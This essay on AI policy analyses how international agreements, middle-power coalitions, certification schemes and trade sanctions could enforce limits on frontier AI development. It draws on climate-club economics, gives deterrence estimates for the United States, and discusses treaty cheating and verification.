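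To put pressure on countries that never join, members of the agreement would also refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. MIRI also suggests banning imports of their AI services and letting countries that join use the members' supervised computing clusters. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment first. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months, because an outsider could build a large data centre in about that time and members might need to respond. A longer period, though, would give the remaining members more time to organise sanctions.

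The weakest point is the council's voting rule. An inspection needs the consent of every council member, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 countries that could approve inspections by majority vote. The newer rule is probably easier for the two superpowers to accept, but the formal procedure would mostly be used against other countries. Each superpower would have to monitor the other with its own intelligence agencies and decide alone whether to punish it.

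### An agreement that middle powers could start

The middle-power agreement could begin without a superpower. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of the world's population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.

Penalties would grow as a country's AI research became more dangerous. Members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then impose broad embargoes, and finally cut all economic ties with the country. The agreement would state in advance which research triggers which penalty, and all members would impose it together, so that the target could not concentrate its retaliation on one of them. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

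The designers hope each new member would make staying outside more costly, as happened with the Montreal Protocol. If one superpower joined, the other would face almost the whole world economy alone.

### Trade that depends on a country's AI rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to, for example, license its frontier developers and large data centres and enforce those licences. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

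The scheme's most useful idea is to make enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. With most sanctions, each government is tempted to let others bear the cost. Under this scheme, governments that wanted to avoid enforcing the rules would have to agree to change them. But if a country with a large market left, others might have to choose between trading with it and staying in the scheme, and more could leave.

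Trager and colleagues model this partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this prevented.

World trade law would probably allow such bans if they were based on an agreed standard and did not discriminate arbitrarily. A government might have to show that its ban helped reduce the risk and that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

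A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would be harder to enforce at customs than to defend legally. A car designed with uncertified AI looks like any other car. Circuit boards cleaned with CFCs posed a similar problem because they contained no CFCs. A ban on AI services or chips would be easier to enforce. The scheme also exempts AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence agencies, so a state determined to race could move its most dangerous projects into those programs.

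| | MIRI's agreement | Middle-power agreement | Certification scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the penalty | Members, led by the US and China | All members together | Each certified country, under its own laws |
| What triggers it | Training, chips or research beyond the limits, or refusal to join | AI research beyond stated red lines | Rules that fall below the standard |
| First measures | Denial of chips; economic sanctions | Trade restrictions on AI | Bans on AI-related trade |
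| Last measure | Military strikes | Economic isolation, then self-defence | Continued exclusion from AI-related trade |

### National laws

The American proposals of 2026 work mainly through domestic regulation. Three major ones would each let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If such a rule covered foreign models sold in the United States, it would work like an import ban, but it would not stop a foreign developer from training a model at home and selling it elsewhere.

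The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A domestic ban cannot by itself stop a laboratory in Beijing. The president could use existing export control and financial sanctions laws to pressure other countries, but Chinese leaders would have little reason to give in unless the United States offered to lift the pressure in return for a matching Chinese ban.

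The European Union already ties market access to AI rules. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These penalties fall on one company, so they are much weaker than sanctions on its home country.

### The economics of a club

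The middle-power agreement and the certification scheme resemble the climate club, an idea from the economist William Nordhaus. Climate agreements suffer from free-riding, which means that a country benefits from other countries' cuts in emissions whether or not it makes its own. In *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), a simple model in which countries differ only in size shows how much this matters. A country that considers only its own interest will accept a carbon price of

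carbon price = its share of the world economy × worldwide damage per tonne

If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of the world economy will pay only $10 to avoid emitting it. Given the actual sizes of countries, the average carbon price would be about 12% of the efficient price.

Voluntary coalitions barely improve on this. As a coalition grows, each member must do more, and leaving becomes more attractive because the rest will still make most of their cuts. In the model, coalitions of identical countries are stable only if they have two or three members. Ten such countries would form five pairs and reach a fifth of the efficient price.

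Nordhaus proposes that members charge non-members the same percentage tariff on everything they sell to members. A country joins if the tariff would cost it more than cutting its emissions. He finds that a fairly low tariff brings in most countries as long as the club's carbon price is no more than $50 a tonne. Without a penalty, only coalitions that cut emissions very little are stable.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, use a more detailed model of world trade, in which outsiders can retaliate with their own trade taxes. They look for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join the club. If the EU and the United States start the club, that price is $53 a tonne and world emissions fall by 18.6%. If China is also a founder, the price is $89 and emissions fall by 28%, which is 68% of the best achievable cut. A club founded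 by the EU alone achieves 33% of the best achievable cut.

### Where the model fits AI, and where it fails

The EU result is encouraging for middle powers because a club founded without either superpower still gets both to join. But a founder with a smaller market has to set a lower carbon price, or other countries will prefer to pay the tariff. Requiring outside audits of AI developers is like setting a low carbon price, while banning superintelligence is like setting one far above any in these models, at least for a government that expects to win the race.

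The model is also evidence for making the penalty broad. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find that taxing imports for their carbon content, without threatening other trade, corrects only 3.4% of the excess emissions that free-riding causes. A ban on uncertified AI products would have a similar problem, since it would protect the banning country's own market but a foreign developer with enough customers elsewhere could ignore it. A threat to restrict trade with the developer's whole country would be harder to ignore.

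Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club, including that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves. A small tariff meets this condition because it raises revenue. But stopping chip exports would deprive ASML and TSMC of some of their best customers, and members that banned American AI services would lose access to some of the best models.

Even an imperfect climate club reduces the damage with every tonne of emissions its members avoid. By contrast, MIRI argues that a single reckless project outside an agreement to limit superintelligence could cancel the caution of all its members. The design of a climate club also assumes that a country will face much the same choice every year, whereas a country that expects to win the AI race soon may think it will never have to deal with the club again.

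Members of a climate club would still need to agree on a carbon price, which the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, expects to be difficult. Governments would have at least as much trouble choosing a limit on AI training, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

### A middle-power coalition in numbers

Suppose the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea, Taiwan and India signed the middle-power agreement. The shares below are approximate and are based on International Monetary Fund and United Nations estimates for 2025.

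| Member | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Main hold on the chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18.0% | 5.5% | ASML's lithography machines (Netherlands) and the optics inside them (Germany) |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.5% | Chipmaking tools, silicon wafers and specialised chemicals |
| Britain | 3.4% | 0.8% | Arm's processor designs |
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% | Little |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 0.6% | High-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung |
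| Taiwan | 0.8% | 0.3% | TSMC's factories |
| India | 3.5% | 17.8% | Little |
| Total | 32.9% | 27.0% | |

The coalition passes both thresholds only because it includes India. The other six countries have 29% of world GDP but only 9% of the population. Replacing India with Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria would add roughly 10% of the population, which would still leave the coalition just short of 20%. The countries that matter most for chips therefore cannot start the agreement alone. They would have to persuade large developing countries that expect to gain a lot from cheap AI.

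To deter the United States from racing, these seven members could threaten to cut off about half of its trade. Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare's *The US Gains from Trade* (2018) estimates that losing all foreign trade would cost the country between 2% and 8% of its GDP. If losing half cost half as much, the loss would be 1% to 4%, or about $0.3 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year in an economy of $31 trillion. The loss could be larger at first, because these estimates allow time to adjust.

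If American leaders expect isolation to last five years, the total loss at the highest figure is $6 trillion. If they also think there is an even chance that the coalition will carry out its threat, the expected loss is $3 trillion.

Now suppose they believe that winning the race would permanently raise American output by 10%, or $3.1 trillion a year. With future income discounted at 5% a year, that is worth

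$3.1 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $62 trillion

If ignoring the agreement raises their chance of winning by 30 percentage points, they expect to gain $18.6 trillion. That is six times the expected loss from sanctions, and three times the loss if sanctions were certain. The coalition could deter them only if ignoring the agreement raised their chance of winning by less than about five points, or ten if sanctions were certain.

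These assumptions about the prize are invented, and leaders who expect military dominance would value it more highly. But the same coalition could easily enforce a smaller demand. If accepting outside audits cost American developers $20 billion a year, refusing would save them $100 billion over five years. A 5% chance of the sanctions would outweigh that saving.

Members would also lose a great deal by carrying out the threat. Canada sends more than two-thirds of its goods exports to the United States, so its losses would be far larger relative to its economy. American leaders know this and might think the chance of sanctions is well below one half.

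Denying the United States chips looks more promising than threatening its trade, because it could work even if the harm were smaller than the expected gains from AI, and the country could not quickly replace what these members supply. However, American companies would keep their existing chips, and Micron, Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants would still make some components in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years, a fixed stock of chips could do what would have taken nine times as many at the start.

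The United States could retaliate against the same companies with its foreign direct product rule. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, points out that the rule already covers some foreign-made chipmaking equipment. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source built in San Diego, so the coalition's strongest sanction against the United States depends partly on American supply. China would be less able to retaliate this way, but it has already lost access to those machines and could withhold magnets and other materials.

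### Keeping the members together

A superpower could put pressure on individual members, for example by offering South Korea a favourable trade deal and threatening to withdraw its troops from Japan, until too few members remained for the coalition to be effective. American pressure of this kind worked against South Korea's and Taiwan's nuclear programmes, and both countries still rely on the United States for protection.

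Under the agreement, members would impose penalties at the same time and share the burden of any retaliation. This would keep a small country from facing retaliation alone, but members could share the burden of tariffs more easily than the loss of an American security guarantee. Members could add heavy penalties for leaving, or compensate those with the most to lose, as the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund did. Compensation seems more promising, because harsh exit penalties might also discourage countries from joining.

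Some of these countries may prefer to bargain with the United States. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that middle powers should help the United States compete with China and use its need for them as leverage. This could benefit a member, but it would also give the United States what the coalition is trying to withhold. The coalition could survive only if its governments feared the race even if their own ally won it.

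### Acting before a lead becomes decisive

If a superpower believed it was two years from superintelligence, it might accept almost any temporary economic loss. The middle-power agreement's supporters acknowledge this and want members to act early. Early sanctions would also cost less, since mild restrictions might be enough while leaders were still unsure how much AI was worth. But governments usually accept the costs of sanctions only once a danger is obvious.

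If economic pressure came too late, the agreement would depend on military force. A threat by Canada or Germany to attack data centres in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads would be hard to believe. Threats between the United States and China, as in MIRI's draft, would be more credible but also much more dangerous, because one mistaken accusation could start a war.

Even a late sanction could delay the target country somewhat if it stopped chip deliveries, which is another reason to prefer sanctions that deny supplies. It would work best if members had already counted the chips in the country and knew how long those chips would last.

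### Secret projects and cheating

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) reject formal limits on American AI. They argue that countries cheat on treaties when their security is at stake, and that authoritarian governments would use American restraint to catch up with or overtake the United States. They also doubt that rivals would open their models and data to foreign inspectors, or could agree on what "safe" AI means.

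Their last objection applies to a treaty about an AI model's values, but much less to a cap on training, because inspectors can check a cap without settling what "safe" means. McBride and Thierer accept that monitoring nuclear programmes can be effective, partly because the necessary components are scarce and hard to obtain. The most advanced AI chips are also scarce, and come from even fewer suppliers.

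McBride and Thierer expect this advantage to disappear as training gets cheaper. They are only partly right. Frontier models now need far more chips than when they wrote, although matching the previous year's best model takes fewer chips than that model did. If the number of chips needed to match a given model falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 after three years and fewer than 16 after six. By then, a secret project could train it on the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored.

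This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies and a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, track their employment and protect those who report violations. This might expose a large programme, as an informer exposed Taiwan's, but it would require intrusive monitoring of people who had committed no crime. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether governments would accept enough monitoring to verify a ban.

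The risk McBride and Thierer describe is therefore most serious for a ban on research and least serious for a limit on very large training runs in the next few years.

### If both sides fear the result

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the beliefs behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would give one country overwhelming power, its rivals have a reason to attack before the project is finished. The developer might also lose control of what it builds. A government that accepted this argument would prefer that nobody built superintelligence and would mainly need assurance that its rival had stopped too, so good verification would matter more than heavy penalties.

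Suppose a rival has already stopped. A country gains nothing by cheating if

k × D > (1 − k) × W

where k is the chance that building superintelligence ends in disaster, D is what the country would lose in the disaster, and W is what it would gain if all went well. With a 10% chance of disaster, the loss has to be more than nine times the gain. With a 2% chance, it has to be more than 49 times. Leaders who count human extinction as an almost unlimited loss would stop in either case, but those who consider extinction impossible might continue.

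Fear of disaster is less likely to restrain a country whose rival has not stopped, because the country may conclude that the disaster will happen whether or not it takes part, and that it might as well try to win. Sanctions could still help by convincing each side that the other would be punished for cheating, even if the penalty alone were too small to stop a determined government. Finke, who assumes that neither side could shut down the other's AI, thinks the main harm to a great power that broke an agreement would be to its reputation.

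Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on leaders sharing the fear. President Trump does not seem to share it enough to accept a treaty, since in November 2026 he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. If leaders came to share their view of the danger, the sanctions clauses would be needed mainly for the few governments that still disagreed.
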